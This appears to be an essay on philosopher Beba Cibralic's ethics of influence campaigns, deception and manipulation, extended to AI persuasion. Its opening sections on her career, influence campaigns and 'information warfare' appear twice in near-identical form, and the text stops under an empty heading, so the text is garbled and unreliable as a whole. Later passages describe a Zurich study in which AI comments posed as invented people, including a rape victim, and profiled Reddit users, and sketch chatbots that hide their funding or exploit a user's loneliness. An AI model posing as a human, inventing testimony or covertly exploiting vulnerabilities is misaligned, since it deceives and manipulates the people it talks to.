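# Beba Cibralic on AI persuasion, manipulation and deception

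## Who Beba Cibralic is, and why Cibralic rejects the idea of information warfare

Beba Cibralic is a philosopher who studies how people, governments and, more recently, machines influence what others believe and do. She began with the online campaigns that states run against foreign populations, and developed an account of when such influence is wrong. Much of her later writing, usually with co-authors, is about artificial intelligence (AI) and includes experiments on whether language models can persuade people. Her ethical account is about states, so applying it to AI is a further inference.

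### Career and writings

Cibralic studied philosophy and political science at Wellesley College, graduating in 2016, and received a master's degree from Peking University in 2018. Her doctorate is from Georgetown University, where the philosopher and law professor David Luban supervised her dissertation, *Reframing Foreign Influence: War, Technology, and Words* (2022). According to the abstract in Georgetown's *Dissertation Defense* notice, she maps foreign influence in one chapter and finds it hard to distinguish from other influence. In another she rejects the usual models from international law, and in the last she asks how social media users should respond to politically disruptive speakers whose information is reliable.

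In 2022 she visited Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, an AI research centre, and became an associate fellow there. The same year, she joined the bank JPMorgan Chase as a responsible AI lead. According to her curriculum vitae, the job included mapping ethical risks across the development of AI systems and advising on particular uses. In 2024 she moved to RAND, an American policy research organisation, where she works on AI governance, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Beba Cibralic* page. In June 2026 RAND published Cibralic, Predd and Girven's *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, a report on what companies, insurers, unions and other bodies outside government can do about AI risk.

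The article "Influence, War, and Ethics" and the chapter "A Topography of Information-Based Foreign Influence" (2024) grew out of the same concerns as her dissertation and deal with states. Her work on AI includes a paper and a book, *Machine Agency* (2025), both with the philosopher James Mattingly, and a 2024 chapter with Rune Nyrup on ways of theorising in AI ethics. She also co-authored *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (2024), an eighteen-author workshop report on AI agents by Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, and the persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026.

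### What an influence campaign is

In the dissertation *Influence, War, and Ethics*, Cibralic (2023) uses "influence" to cover persuasion (convincing someone through reasons), manipulation (steering someone by exploiting their weaknesses, usually without their noticing) and coercion (forcing a choice by threat). Officials and scholars have many names for the organised influence that states direct at one another, including "information operations", "psychological operations" and "reflexive control". Cibralic prefers "information-based influence campaign" and finds that all these labels describe the same structure: an agent, in some context, uses instruments to target an audience for some end.

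Russia's campaign against the United States in 2016 is her main example, and it fills all five places. The agent was the Russian government, the context was a presidential election, and the audience was the American public. Russia used several instruments, two of which the legal scholar Jens David Ohlin describes in *A Roadmap for Fighting Election Interference* (2021). Russian military intelligence hacked the email of Democratic campaign officials and released it through an invented organisation called DC Leaks, a name meant to suggest a Washington insider. The Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in St Petersburg, wrote social media posts that looked American, some of which suggested that the electoral process was rigged and that African Americans should boycott the vote. Russia also worked openly through the state broadcasters RT and Sputnik. US intelligence agencies concluded in January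 2017 that Russia's end was to undermine public faith in the democratic process and damage Hillary Clinton's candidacy.

A campaign can fit the five-part structure without being wrong. A health ministry that advertises vaccines to parents fits it as well as the Internet Research Agency does, so the structure alone can't explain what was wrong with the agency's campaign during the 2016 election. Cibralic rejects three explanations that scholars drew from international law after the election: that such campaigns are a kind of warfare, that they infringe sovereignty, and that they undermine a people's right to determine its own future.

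### The case against "information warfare"

The warfare claim fails under current law. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter lets a state use force in self-defence against an "armed attack", which international lawyers have generally taken to require physical destruction, and a false post on Facebook causes none. Ohlin agrees on this point. Cibralic asks whether we *should* stretch the idea of war to cover influence, whatever the law now says.

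Cibralic starts with how loosely "information warfare" is defined. In a 2020 primer for the US Congress, Catherine Theohary describes it as a strategy that ranges from disinformation to the use of true facts for strategic goals. It can involve propaganda, which for Theohary includes even a government's speeches and press releases. In 1993, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt had predicted something equally broad, which they called "netwar" and which included both public diplomacy and the infiltration of computer networks. A category that covers both press conferences and hacking is little help to a government deciding how to respond to either. Cibralic accepts the term within an armed conflict, where armies have always used information to help them win, but has four reasons for dropping it elsewhere.

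Cibralic's first concern is escalation. If an information campaign counts as an armed attack, the target may respond with military force, even if the campaign destroyed nothing and killed nobody. Treating an ongoing campaign as a war is worse, because the threshold for force has then already been crossed and the target may respond with force at any time. A policy paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, gives the same reason for urging European decision-makers to be extremely careful with war-related terms for "hybrid" threats. It also notes that some European leaders already speak of a de facto state of war with Russia.

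Taken alone, this shows that the word is dangerous but not that it is false. Someone who thought a campaign had done as much harm as a bombing would think the escalation was deserved. Cibralic answers this objection with a further premise, that resort to war needs its own moral justification, which on the usual account includes a just cause, proportionality and the exhaustion of other means. Calling a campaign "war" lets a government act as though it had given that justification. She calls this an "intellectual cheat". I think this is the best of the four arguments because it holds even if influence campaigns are very harmful.

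## Who Beba Cibralic is, and why Cibralic rejects the idea of information warfare

Beba Cibralic is a philosopher who studies how people, governments and, more recently, machines influence what others believe and do. She began with the online campaigns that states run against foreign populations, and developed an account of when such influence is wrong. Much of her later writing, usually with co-authors, is about artificial intelligence (AI), and includes experiments on whether language models can persuade people. Her ethical account is about states, so applying it to AI requires a further inference.

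### Career and writings

Cibralic studied philosophy and political science at Wellesley College, graduated in 2016, and received a master's degree from Peking University in 2018. Her doctorate is from Georgetown University, where the philosopher and law professor David Luban supervised her dissertation, *Reframing Foreign Influence: War, Technology, and Words* (2022). According to the abstract in Georgetown's *Dissertation Defense* notice, Cibralic maps foreign influence in one chapter and finds it hard to distinguish from other influence. She rejects the usual models from international law in another, and in the last she asks how social media users might respond to politically disruptive speakers whose information is reliable.

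In 2022 she visited Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre on AI, and became an associate fellow there. She also joined the bank JPMorgan Chase that year as a responsible AI lead. According to her curriculum vitae, her work there included mapping ethical risks across the development of AI systems and advising on particular uses. In 2024 she moved to RAND, an American policy research organisation, where she works on AI governance, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Beba Cibralic* page. In June 2026 RAND published *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, a report by Cibralic, Predd and Girven on what companies, insurers, unions and other bodies outside government can do about AI risk.

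Her article "Influence, War, and Ethics" and her chapter "A Topography of Information-Based Foreign Influence" (2024) share the dissertation's concerns and deal with states. Her work on AI includes a paper and a book, *Machine Agency* (2025), both with the philosopher James Mattingly, and a 2024 chapter with Rune Nyrup on ways of theorising in AI ethics. She also co-wrote *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report on AI agents with eighteen authors, and co-authored the persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026.

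### What an influence campaign is

Cibralic's dissertation, *Influence, War, and Ethics* (2023), uses "influence" broadly to cover persuasion (convincing someone through reasons), manipulation (steering someone by exploiting their weaknesses, usually without their noticing) and coercion (forcing a choice by threat). Officials and scholars have many names for the organised influence that states direct at one another, such as "information operations", "psychological operations" and "reflexive control". Cibralic prefers "information-based influence campaign" and finds that, whatever the name, the structure is the same. An agent, in some context, uses instruments to target an audience for some end.

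Russia's campaign against the United States in 2016 is her main example, and it has all five elements. The agent was the Russian government, the context a presidential election, and the audience the American public. Jens David Ohlin, a legal scholar at Cornell, describes two of the instruments in *A Roadmap for Fighting Election Interference* (2021). Russian military intelligence hacked the email of Democratic campaign officials and at first released it through an invented organisation called DC Leaks, a name chosen to suggest a Washington insider. The Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in St Petersburg, wrote social media posts that looked American, some of which suggested that the electoral process was rigged and that African Americans should boycott the vote. Russia also worked openly, through the state broadcasters RT and Sputnik. US intelligence agencies concluded in January 2017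 that Moscow's ends were to undermine public faith in the democratic process and to damage Hillary Clinton's candidacy.

A campaign can fit the five-part structure without being wrong. A health ministry that advertises vaccines to parents before the winter fits it as well as the Internet Research Agency does, so the structure alone can't explain what was wrong in 2016. Cibralic rejects the explanations that scholars drew from international law after that year's election, which were that campaigns like the agency's are a kind of warfare, that they infringe sovereignty, or that they undermine a people's right to determine its own future.

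### The case against "information warfare"

Under current law, the claim that influence can be warfare fails. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter permits a state to use force in self-defence against an "armed attack", which international lawyers have generally taken to require physical destruction, and a false post on Facebook causes none. Ohlin agrees on this point. Cibralic asks whether we *should* stretch the idea of war to cover influence, regardless of current law.

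Cibralic begins with how broad the term "information warfare" is. Catherine Theohary, in a 2020 primer for the US Congress, describes it as a strategy that ranges from disinformation to the use of true facts for strategic goals. It can involve propaganda, which for Theohary includes even a government's speeches and press releases. In 1993, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt had predicted something equally broad called "netwar", which included both public diplomacy and the infiltration of computer networks. A category that covers both press conferences and hacking gives a government little help in deciding how to respond to either. Cibralic accepts the term within an armed conflict, where the parties use information, like other tools, to advance their aims, but she gives four reasons for dropping it elsewhere.

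The first is escalation. If a campaign counts as an armed attack, the target may answer with military force, even if the campaign damaged nothing and killed nobody. If an ongoing campaign counts as a war, the problem is worse, because the threshold for force has already been crossed and a forcible response is always an option. For the same reason, a policy paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, urges European decision-makers to be extremely careful with war-related terms for "hybrid" threats. It also notes that some European leaders already speak of a de facto state of war with Russia.

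Taken alone, this shows only that the word is dangerous, not that it is false. Someone who thought a campaign had done as much harm as a bombing would think the escalation was deserved. But Cibralic adds that resort to war needs its own moral justification, which on the usual account includes a just cause, proportionality and the exhaustion of other means. Calling a campaign "war" lets a government act as though it had already given that justification. She calls this an "intellectual cheat", and her objection holds even if influence campaigns are very harmful.

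She also worries that categories are hard to get rid of once people use them. She draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea of "looping kinds", classifications that change the things they classify. Hacking's example is multiple personality disorder. In the eighteenth century some people heard voices or claimed demonic possession, but nobody, including the people themselves, thought they had several personalities. After the first diagnosis in the late nineteenth century, psychiatrists began looking for the disorder and so diagnosed more of it. They told patients about it, and patients came to interpret their own minds that way. "Information warfare" could similarly become established in political institutions, and a good argument against the concept would then not be enough to remove it.

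The comparison is loose. Hacking's patients came to see themselves through the label, whereas here the loop would have to run through ministries and military doctrine, and Cibralic doesn't trace a case where this happened. The point also applies to any new category, including good ones. It does support caution, because a bad category is hard to withdraw, so it is worth settling whether the category is bad before anyone builds a military command around it.

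People who say "information warfare" may only mean it figuratively. Cibralic responds that even a metaphor shapes how we think about the thing it describes, and this one makes a warlike response seem natural. She draws on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's work on conceptual metaphor, the habit of understanding one domain in terms of another, as when a couple say that their relationship is at a crossroads. An obvious objection is that commentators describe football as battle all the time and nobody confuses the two. She replies that football is very different from war, but influence campaigns are close enough to it that scholars seriously debate whether they belong to war, which makes the metaphor confusing.

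That seems partly right, but closeness to armed conflict can't be the only factor. Another of her examples of war language is the "war on drugs". Drug policy is far from armed conflict, yet critics have blamed that phrase for warlike policing. Whether a government has force available and a target to use it on may matter just as much.

Last, the label implies an enemy plan where there may be none. RT and Sputnik, internet trolls and conspiracy theorists all spread bad information, and they may well spread the same stories. Grouping them under one label makes them look like parts of a single campaign, and more impressive than any of them is. Cibralic argues that coordination "should be proven, not assumed". She accepts that it sometimes has been, as with Operation Infektion, the Soviet effort to spread the story that the United States had created AIDS. It has largely been proven for 2016 too,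 where the intelligence agencies described a single strategy that combined covert operations with state media and paid trolls. This reason is therefore weakest in the case she cares about most, and she says herself that where coordination is real, the argument against the label must rest on the other three reasons.

### Sovereignty, and Ohlin's alternative

The sovereignty argument has a simpler defect, which is that disinformation campaigns are, in Ohlin's words, "corrosive, not coercive". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state may not use coercion to intervene in matters another state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system. Most of the experts who drafted the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, concluded that election interference over social media isn't coercive, because it can't compel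 a state to do anything. There is an exception for a foreign power that usurps a function of government, but Cibralic thinks it would be a "radical stretch" to apply it to the 2016 election interference. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt adds that states have long spread propaganda, true and untrue, during one another's elections, and that the targeted states seldom call it illegal.

Some concluded that international law has little to offer here. Hollis (2018), in *The Influence of War; The War for Influence*, doubted that it could govern influence operations, except in a few cases such as incitement to genocide. Ohlin instead proposed rebuilding the legal case on self-determination, an idea that goes back to his 2017 article *Did Russian Cyber Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?*. *The Promise of Self-Determination* (Ohlin 2020) describes self-determination as a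 binding right that lawyers had long ignored. Ohlin told the Center on National Security (2020) that he had expected an easy answer on whether Russia broke the law, but found scholars disagreeing even about which framework to use.

Ohlin argues that a people has a collective right to choose its political future, which in a democracy it exercises through elections and the public argument before them. For the choice to be the people's own, there has to be a line between members and outsiders. Democracies already draw this line in law, and hardly anyone objects. They restrict who may vote and ban foreign campaign donations, and in the United States the Foreign Agents Registration Act requires those who lobby for a foreign state to identify themselves. Foreigners may still say openly what they think of the candidates, and voters who know where an opinion comes from can treat it as an outsider's.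 But when a foreign state joins the argument systematically and in disguise, an outsider's will passes for part of the people's own. Domestic liars do damage too, but in his view they are members of the polity, so their lies don't replace its will with someone else's.

This approach has several strengths. It explains why 2016 seemed wrong to people who weren't bothered by equally false claims from American commentators. It covers disguised opinion as well as disguised lies, which matters because much of what trolls post is opinion and so can't be false. Unlike an approach based on the quality of information, it also lets a government act without ruling on what is true. Ohlin points out that one can define and fight foreign interference by its source alone, whichever candidate it helps. Robert Clarke, reviewing Ohlin's book in *Is cyber-election interference a violation of the right to self-determination?*,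 called it a valuable correction to the debate. Philipp Rothkirch, whose argument Völkerrechtsblog reports, also wants lawyers to use the right to self-determination, in the form that treaties give it.

Lawyers object that groups usually invoke self-determination to found a state or escape colonial rule, and Americans as a whole are doing neither. Cibralic notes this objection but doesn't rely on it, since the law could change. She thinks Ohlin conflates a claim about disguise with a claim about foreigners, and that only the claim about disguise is sound.

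### Three objections to Ohlin

One of Cibralic's objections is that ideas have no nationality. Suppose a Fox News presenter forms an opinion partly from articles on Sputnik. It is hard to say at what point the opinion became foreign. Or suppose an idea starts on Fox News, Russian accounts amplify it because it is powerful, and it comes back and spreads across American platforms. Cibralic concludes that a framework that depends on a firm boundary between foreign and domestic doesn't fit online speech. She also cites research that traces many of democracies' information problems to domestic sources, including traditional media.

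Ohlin could answer that his rules classify speakers rather than ideas. Who ran an account is a matter of fact. It may be hard to discover, but American prosecutors did indict the Internet Research Agency in 2018, and Cibralic agrees that one can show that Russia mounted a campaign. Her objection is stronger against his claim that outsiders *displaced* the people's will. To establish that, one would have to separate the foreign contribution to a debate from what Americans were already saying to each other, and it is doubtful that anyone can, because ideas circulate in loops.

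She also argues, crediting Luban with the point, that a foreign campaign cannot succeed without a willing domestic audience. If Americans seek out a story, argue about it and pass it on, then at least some of them found it worth discussing, and choosing what to discuss is part of governing oneself. The polity is therefore "less passive" than Ohlin supposes. She anticipates the objection that the audience was duped and would not have spread the material had it known the source. She replies briefly that this is possible but not strong enough to show that self-determination has been undermined.

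The argument needs more than willing uptake. The same article lists deception among the kinds of influence that people generally find unacceptable, and explains it by asking whether the person would have consented if the deception had not occurred. For people who share posts, the answer varies. Someone who passed on John Podesta's leaked emails, which were authentic, might well have done so whoever leaked them, so their willingness counts for something. A call for African Americans to stay at home on election day is different, because much of its force comes from seeming to be advice from fellow citizens with the same stake in the result. A reader who shares it under that impression does so by choice, but misunderstands what they are choosing to do.

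So the fact that people took up the content willingly doesn't answer Ohlin in cases where they did so because of the disguise. How often that happened in 2016 is an empirical question that neither side's argument settles. Ohlin would say it needn't be settled, since he measures the danger of interference by the disruption it could cause, not the damage it did. That is a sensible way to treat a threat, but claiming that interference could cause disruption is weaker than claiming that Americans actually lost control of their election.

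However, if the duping is what spoils the uptake, attention shifts from the foreigner to the lie, where Cibralic thinks it belongs. Her remaining objection is that Ohlin's best argument was always about deception. A right-wing American troll who poses online as a liberal Democrat misleads readers about who is speaking, just as the St Petersburg accounts did, and in some cases that seems wrong too. But nobody outside the polity is involved, so Ohlin's theory can't count it as an offence against self-determination. The wrong in misleading people about who is speaking must therefore have some other basis.

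This argument works, but it proves less than Cibralic wants. It shows that deception can be wrong when no foreigner is involved, but not that foreign involvement never makes deception worse. Theft, for example, is wrong whoever commits it, but worse when a trustee does. The ban on foreign campaign donations suggests that foreignness sometimes matters by itself, since it applies even to foreigners who give openly. Cibralic calls such laws important, but replies that one can endorse them without wanting to single out every foreign speaker in every context. That is true, but Ohlin's argument only requires singling them out in elections.

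Neither Cibralic nor Ohlin objects to foreigners arguing openly about an American election, and both condemn what the Internet Research Agency did, but they disagree about remedies. Ohlin wants social media firms to label political posts of foreign origin, and suggests presuming that accounts are foreign until their owners show otherwise. Cibralic thinks a system that singles out foreigners for being foreign has "the wrong target". It would label a Canadian who gives an honest opinion under her own name, but not an American troll posing as a Democrat.

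## When influence is wrong: deception, false information and manipulation

In the second half of "Influence, War, and Ethics", Cibralic tries to explain what was wrong with the 2016 campaign by looking at how a speaker treats an audience rather than at the speaker's nationality. She begins with a case that doesn't involve states.

In Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, Lady Russell talks Anne Elliot out of marrying the man she loves. Lady Russell was the best friend of Anne's late mother. She has Anne's interests at heart, and Anne trusts her, but her advice is bad, and seven years later Anne falls in love with the same man again. Many people would say that Lady Russell did nothing wrong in trying to persuade Anne, because she gave reasons, as people do when they ask for a raise. Others would judge persuasion by its purpose, because Lady Macbeth also gives reasons when she persuades her husband to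 kill the king. Still others would first want to know more about the two women, because Anne yielded partly to Lady Russell's authority and not only to her arguments.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

Cibralic notes that people generally accept persuasion but condemn coercion, which works by threat, and deception, which obtains consent the person would otherwise have refused.

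Manipulation is harder to define, and she relies on other people's work to do so. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. These include biases such as giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. The manipulator uses them to steer the person towards the manipulator's ends. Victims may lose money, but Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to run their own life. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint knows what is happening and why they are doing it, whereas a manipulated person thinks the decision was all their own.

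Under this definition, a speaker can manipulate someone with a true statement by choosing and framing it to exploit a bias. The manipulated person can even end up better off, because the definition concerns only how the decision was made.

Persuasion and manipulation overlap in practice. Lady Macbeth gives her husband reasons while working on his emotions, and many advertisements also combine reasons with emotional appeals. Cibralic looks for features that count against a campaign rather than trying to draw a clean line between the two categories.

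### From five factors to two

Hollis, the legal scholar who doubted that international law could govern influence operations, had already proposed five such features:

- **Transparency.** A "white" operation is open about who is behind it, a "gray" one leaves the source unclear, and a "black" one points falsely to somebody else, often an adversary.
- **Deception.** The content may be accurate, like John Podesta's leaked emails, or it may be disinformation.
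- **Purpose.** Some operations try to shift general attitudes, while others aim at a particular act, such as a vote.
- **Scale.** Influence used to be expensive and its results modest. The internet changed both.
- **Effects.** An operation is worse the more certain it is to cost people a measurable part of their agency.

Hollis offers these mostly as questions. He asks, for instance, whether white operations might be inherently more acceptable than black ones, and which purposes should rule an operation out. Cibralic calls the framework promising, partly because it doesn't depend on whether the speaker is foreign.

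Cibralic objects that Hollis tries to separate influence that is a normal part of human interaction from influence that is controversial, when plenty of influence is both. Espionage and political advertisements that target cognitive biases are examples. She also objects that he lists things that are suspect in themselves beside things that aren't. Deceiving people is morally questionable even on a small scale and for a good purpose, but whether reaching a large audience is questionable depends on what the speaker tells them.

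Cibralic keeps the two of Hollis's factors that she thinks are suspect in themselves, and renames them. She calls his "transparency" speaker-identity deception, which covers whether speakers are honest, silent or lying about who they are. She calls his "deception" information quality, which covers whether the content is true, accurate and not misleading. She sets aside speakers' intentions as too slippery, though she says she will discuss them where relevant.

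The complaint about scale is fair, but it doesn't justify dropping effects. Hollis uses "bad effect" to mean a loss of agency, which is very close to the harm that makes manipulation wrong on the account Cibralic has just endorsed. If anything on his list is bad in itself, loss of agency is. Cibralic brings back both purpose and effects when she gets to difficult cases.

### Why a false identity is worse than none

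Lying about who you are is open to the same objections as other lies. Cibralic collects several of these, most of them from the philosopher Claudia Mills. One is that a false belief is a kind of injury even if nothing bad comes of it, and another is that many lies betray trust. But she puts more weight on a reason specific to identity. Knowing who is speaking helps people judge whether to believe them. A reader who mistakes a National Rifle Association lobbyist for a neighbour has no reason to discount the lobbyist's post about gun control, check it elsewhere or ask whether someone is trying to manipulate them.

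Anonymity is different from a false identity because the reader of an unsigned post knows that they don't know who wrote it, and can be as cautious as they like. A false identity makes the reader think they know who the author is when they don't.

Cibralic says that speakers can mislead people by not disclosing who they are. Hiding your name can deceive people on Facebook, where readers expect to know who is speaking, but it may deceive nobody on Reddit, where most people use pseudonyms. She adds that concealment may be deceptive when the speaker knows that the audience will probably credit the message to someone else in particular, which gives the speaker the benefit of a false identity without claiming one.

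China's "50c army" is an example of a state using false identities to influence its own citizens. These commentators, named for what they reportedly earn per post, pose as ordinary social media users and write positive messages to change the subject or crowd out criticism.

### Two hard cases

Cibralic then tests her suspicion of false identities against two cases in which the speaker lies about nothing else.

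In one case, government employees join violent extremist communities online and try to get members to question their beliefs. Everything they say is true and not misleading, except what they say about who they are. The members would refuse to talk to them if they knew their real identities. The case has real precedents. British government officials have used aliases online, and in 2009 the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule suggested that officials might enter chat rooms, even under false identities, to cast doubt on conspiracy theories.

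In the other case, the US government has true and worrying information about what China is doing in Latin America, and thinks the public should know. But people there distrust whatever it says because of its record of violence in the region, and Cibralic calls this reputation well deserved. So its employees hide who they are and pass the information to local media.

She thinks the deception is arguably justified in both cases, because it serves an arguably good end that the speakers couldn't otherwise reach. She considers three views on whether the speakers are also manipulating their hearers.

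Cibralic rejects the view that lying about your identity always manipulates the hearer to some degree, because it is far too broad. On that view, a newspaper's readers would be manipulated whenever a source who hid or lied about her identity gave the press accurate information.

Another possibility is that such deception manipulates only when it disrupts or undermines the hearer's capacity to make decisions. The last, which she calls "perhaps the most promising", is that nearly all such deception manipulates, but that manipulation is sometimes permissible, depending on its purpose and on how severe and invasive it is. Strong emotional appeals to a violent extremist may be acceptable, while brainwashing is not. She doesn't choose between these two possibilities.

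The two views differ on whether the same conversation is manipulative. Suppose an undercover official shows an extremist accurate evidence that the group's leader has lied to its members, and the extremist thinks it over and leaves. If manipulation requires damage to the capacity to decide, the official probably didn't manipulate the extremist, who weighed good evidence and reached a sensible conclusion. If nearly all identity deception is manipulation, the official did manipulate the extremist and needs a justification, which the danger of violence may provide. The difference matters in practice when the purpose is bad. If a rival extremist group sent in its own infiltrator with the same true evidence to poach members, this still wouldn't be manipulation on the capacity view, but on the other view it would be unjustified manipulation.

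Her objection to the broad verdict draws much of its force from sources who merely hide their names, but by her own distinction an openly anonymous source needn't be deceiving anyone. The objection also seems to count against the verdict she likes best. If it is absurd to say that nearly every such source manipulates the public, adding that the manipulation is often permissible doesn't make the claim less absurd. The capacity view avoids this problem, and it is the view she uses when she concludes that identity deception should concern us when it undermines someone's capacity to decide.

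The capacity view may also distinguish the two hard cases, which she treats alike. In Latin America, the audience's distrust is a reasonable way of deciding how much to believe, and the source is disguised to keep people from applying it. A newspaper that checks the story before printing it would repair some of the damage, but an editor who knew the real source would probably check harder and ask what the Americans had left out. It is less clear that an extremist's refusal to listen to any official protects good judgment in the same way.

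### When hostile speakers tell the truth

Information quality looks like the easier factor. False and misleading claims do harm regardless of who spreads them or why. Cibralic blames them for polarisation, distrust of public institutions and the loss of shared facts to argue from. She thinks we should worry less about where information came from if it is true, accurate and not misleading.

People can use the truth for bad ends. Russian agents leaked authentic emails in 2016 to damage a candidate. (The American government also had political ends when it released accurate information about Russia's aggression towards Ukraine in early 2022.) In *Reframing Foreign Influence*, Cibralic also looks at this tension from the perspective of social media users.

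In the article, Cibralic considers an objection she credits to Luban. Democracies depend on disagreement, but beyond some threshold it may turn into violence or even civil war. A hostile state might choose true stories precisely to push a country past that threshold, and surely that isn't permissible just because the stories are true.

Cibralic replies that the effects of information are hard to predict, and that we may accept some risk for the sake of an environment in which people tell the truth. This is a strong argument against suppressing true stories, since a government that could ban accurate reporting because it might cause unrest would ban a great deal of it. But it is a weak defence of the hostile state, which is *trying* to cause violence. Someone who tries to start a fire isn't excused because fires are hard to predict. The reply shows that other people should be slow to interfere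 with the speech, not that the speaker acts permissibly.

Her definition of quality handles some of these cases better, because it requires that information not mislead. If a state leaks one party's embarrassing emails and withholds the other's, voters may get a false picture even though every email is genuine. But the definition doesn't cover a balanced, accurate campaign that is meant to inflame people.

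*The Ethics of Military Influence Operations* (Skerker, 2023) describes a 1964 operation in which the Czechoslovak security service sank chests of authentic Nazi documents in a lake where it knew a television crew would be filming. The crew found them, and the publicity helped to extend West Germany's time limit for prosecuting Nazi crimes. Although that was arguably a good result, Skerker judges the operation unjust because it aimed to lower West Germany's standing for the benefit of totalitarian states. Someone who judged the operation only by the quality of its information would find little to object to beyond the staged discovery.

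### Can an account without rules guide anyone?

Cibralic says her two factors can't settle whether a campaign is permissible, but they can give "a better grip" on how strong a justification the speaker has. She leaves the case-by-case decisions to "some kind of authority". She calls her approach contextual and Ohlin's categorical, since he condemns identity deception by foreign actors as such.

This still gives officials some guidance. A disguised campaign needs a justification that an open one doesn't, and a campaign that is both disguised and false is the hardest to justify. The problem is that in both hard cases, the government that wants to deceive is also the body most likely to decide whether the deception is justified, and governments tend to judge their own purposes favorably.

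Skerker has the same kind of operation in mind and proposes a test of four questions, intended for junior service members. Is the content deceptive, or likely to stir up anti-social emotions such as hatred? Is the audience *liable* to deception, meaning that deceiving them wouldn't wrong them? Is the purpose just? Are the side effects proportionate to that purpose? People become liable by violating others' rights or plotting to, or by joining a contest such as espionage in which both sides expect tricks. Skerker considers it presumptively immoral to deceive anyone else, including about who is speaking.

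Skerker's closest match to the Latin American case is LC-Cassock, a CIA operation of the 1960s. The agency printed near-exact copies of East German magazines, including the usual socialist propaganda, and slipped in accurate reports about the West and about failures of the East German government. The readers weren't liable to deception, so the operation should fail the test. He is still inclined to excuse it, because the forgers used deception to undo the deception of the magazines they imitated. But he worries that the CIA couldn't have protected readers from reprisals if they acted on what they learned.

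By that reasoning, the Latin American operation looks wrong, because its audience isn't liable to be deceived and, where local newspapers are honest, there is no deception to undo. In the extremist case, members who are planning violence have forfeited their right to honest dealing, but a curious teenager reading the same forum has not. Cibralic's version of the case doesn't distinguish between them, and it should, because an undercover official who posts in a group is talking to everyone in it.

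Skerker also makes exceptions, so his view is closer to Cibralic's than "rules" and "context" suggest. But his default is stricter, because an official must assume that deceiving innocent people is wrong unless the reasons could be justified to those people. Adding this condition to Cibralic's account would be useful, because the deciding authority would then have someone else's point of view to consider.

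Cibralic hopes that her account will grow into a theory of influence built somewhat like the ethics of war. Rajtmajer and Susser (2020), in *Automated Influence and the Challenge of Cognitive Security*, give a reason for caution about that model. Just war theory bases its demands on the horror of killing. Influence operations kill nobody directly, so a theory that permits war only as a last resort could approve influence nearly every time. They also discuss "defensive manipulation", in which a government answers foreign propaganda by sending its own AI-driven messages to the same audience, and conclude that the bar for justifying it is very high.

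### Applying the two factors to chatbots

Cibralic's article doesn't extend its two factors to AI systems, though Cibralic commented on Tae Wan Kim's paper "Why AI chatbots should practice deceit less than humans" at a workshop in 2023.

A chatbot that poses as a person is a clear case of speaker-identity deception. A well-known example took place on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where users post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In April 2025 its moderators revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been posting AI-written comments there for months without telling anyone. In some comments the AI posed as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers said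 telling users would have made the study unfeasible. After the outcry they decided not to publish it.

Reddit's norm of anonymity doesn't cover these accounts. Cibralic uses Reddit as an example of a place where hiding your identity may deceive nobody, but a pseudonym there hides *which* person is speaking, and readers still assume that it is a person. Readers of r/changemyview had particular reason to assume this, because the rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. Even an account that never claimed to be human would have benefited from that assumption, which its operators knew to be false.

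The invented biographies are worse, and they show that the two factors aren't always separate. When someone argues about sexual violence "as a victim", their experience is part of the evidence. If they invented that experience, the comment is false as well as disguised. The experiment is therefore hard to defend by comparison with the undercover officials, who lie only about who they are. The users were also not extremists planning violence, and on Skerker's test nothing had made them liable to deception, even if the researchers could say, as the officials can, that their purpose required concealment. By agreeing to hear arguments from strangers, the users had not agreed to hear made-up testimony.

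A drug company could fund a health chatbot that tells users it is a machine, says only true things, and recommends the company's drug to people it would help, but hides the funding. Judged by information quality, the chatbot does nothing wrong as long as its answers don't mislead by omission. It is still wrong as speaker-identity deception, as with the gun lobbyist, because a patient who knew about the funding would ask about the alternatives. On the capacity view, whether this is manipulation depends on how much it matters that the patient doesn't ask. It matters little if the drug is the only treatment, but a great deal if a cheaper treatment works as well.

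*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) makes a different distinction. It defines *rationally persuasive* generative AI as relying on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, and *manipulative* generative AI as exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information. It also distinguishes harm caused by the outcome of persuasion from harm caused by the process, so a system can wrong someone by how it changed their mind even if the new belief does them good.

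The drug company's assistant could pass as rationally persuasive on this definition, at least if "information" means what it tells patients about drugs. By considering the speaker, Cibralic picks up something that a test of the arguments alone can miss. But neither of her two factors detects the problem with a companion app that is open about being an AI and about who owns it, never states a falsehood, and mentions its paid subscription late at night because it has learned that the user is lonely then. El-Sayed and co-authors would call this manipulative, and so would Susser and colleagues if the user doesn't notice the timing. Cibralic's article contains grounds for objecting, in its account of manipulation and in the loss of agency that Hollis listed under effects, but she left both out when she reduced his five factors to two.

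## Do language models persuade by understanding the person?

A companion app that mentions its subscription when a user is lonely depends on information about that user. A chatbot could also persuade people without any information about them, by using arguments that work on nearly everyone. Cibralic and five co-authors, led by Jared Moore of Stanford University, designed a game to find out which method language models use. By "persuasion" they mean any success in changing someone's choice through conversation, whether or not it works by giving reasons.

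### Predicting people and changing their minds

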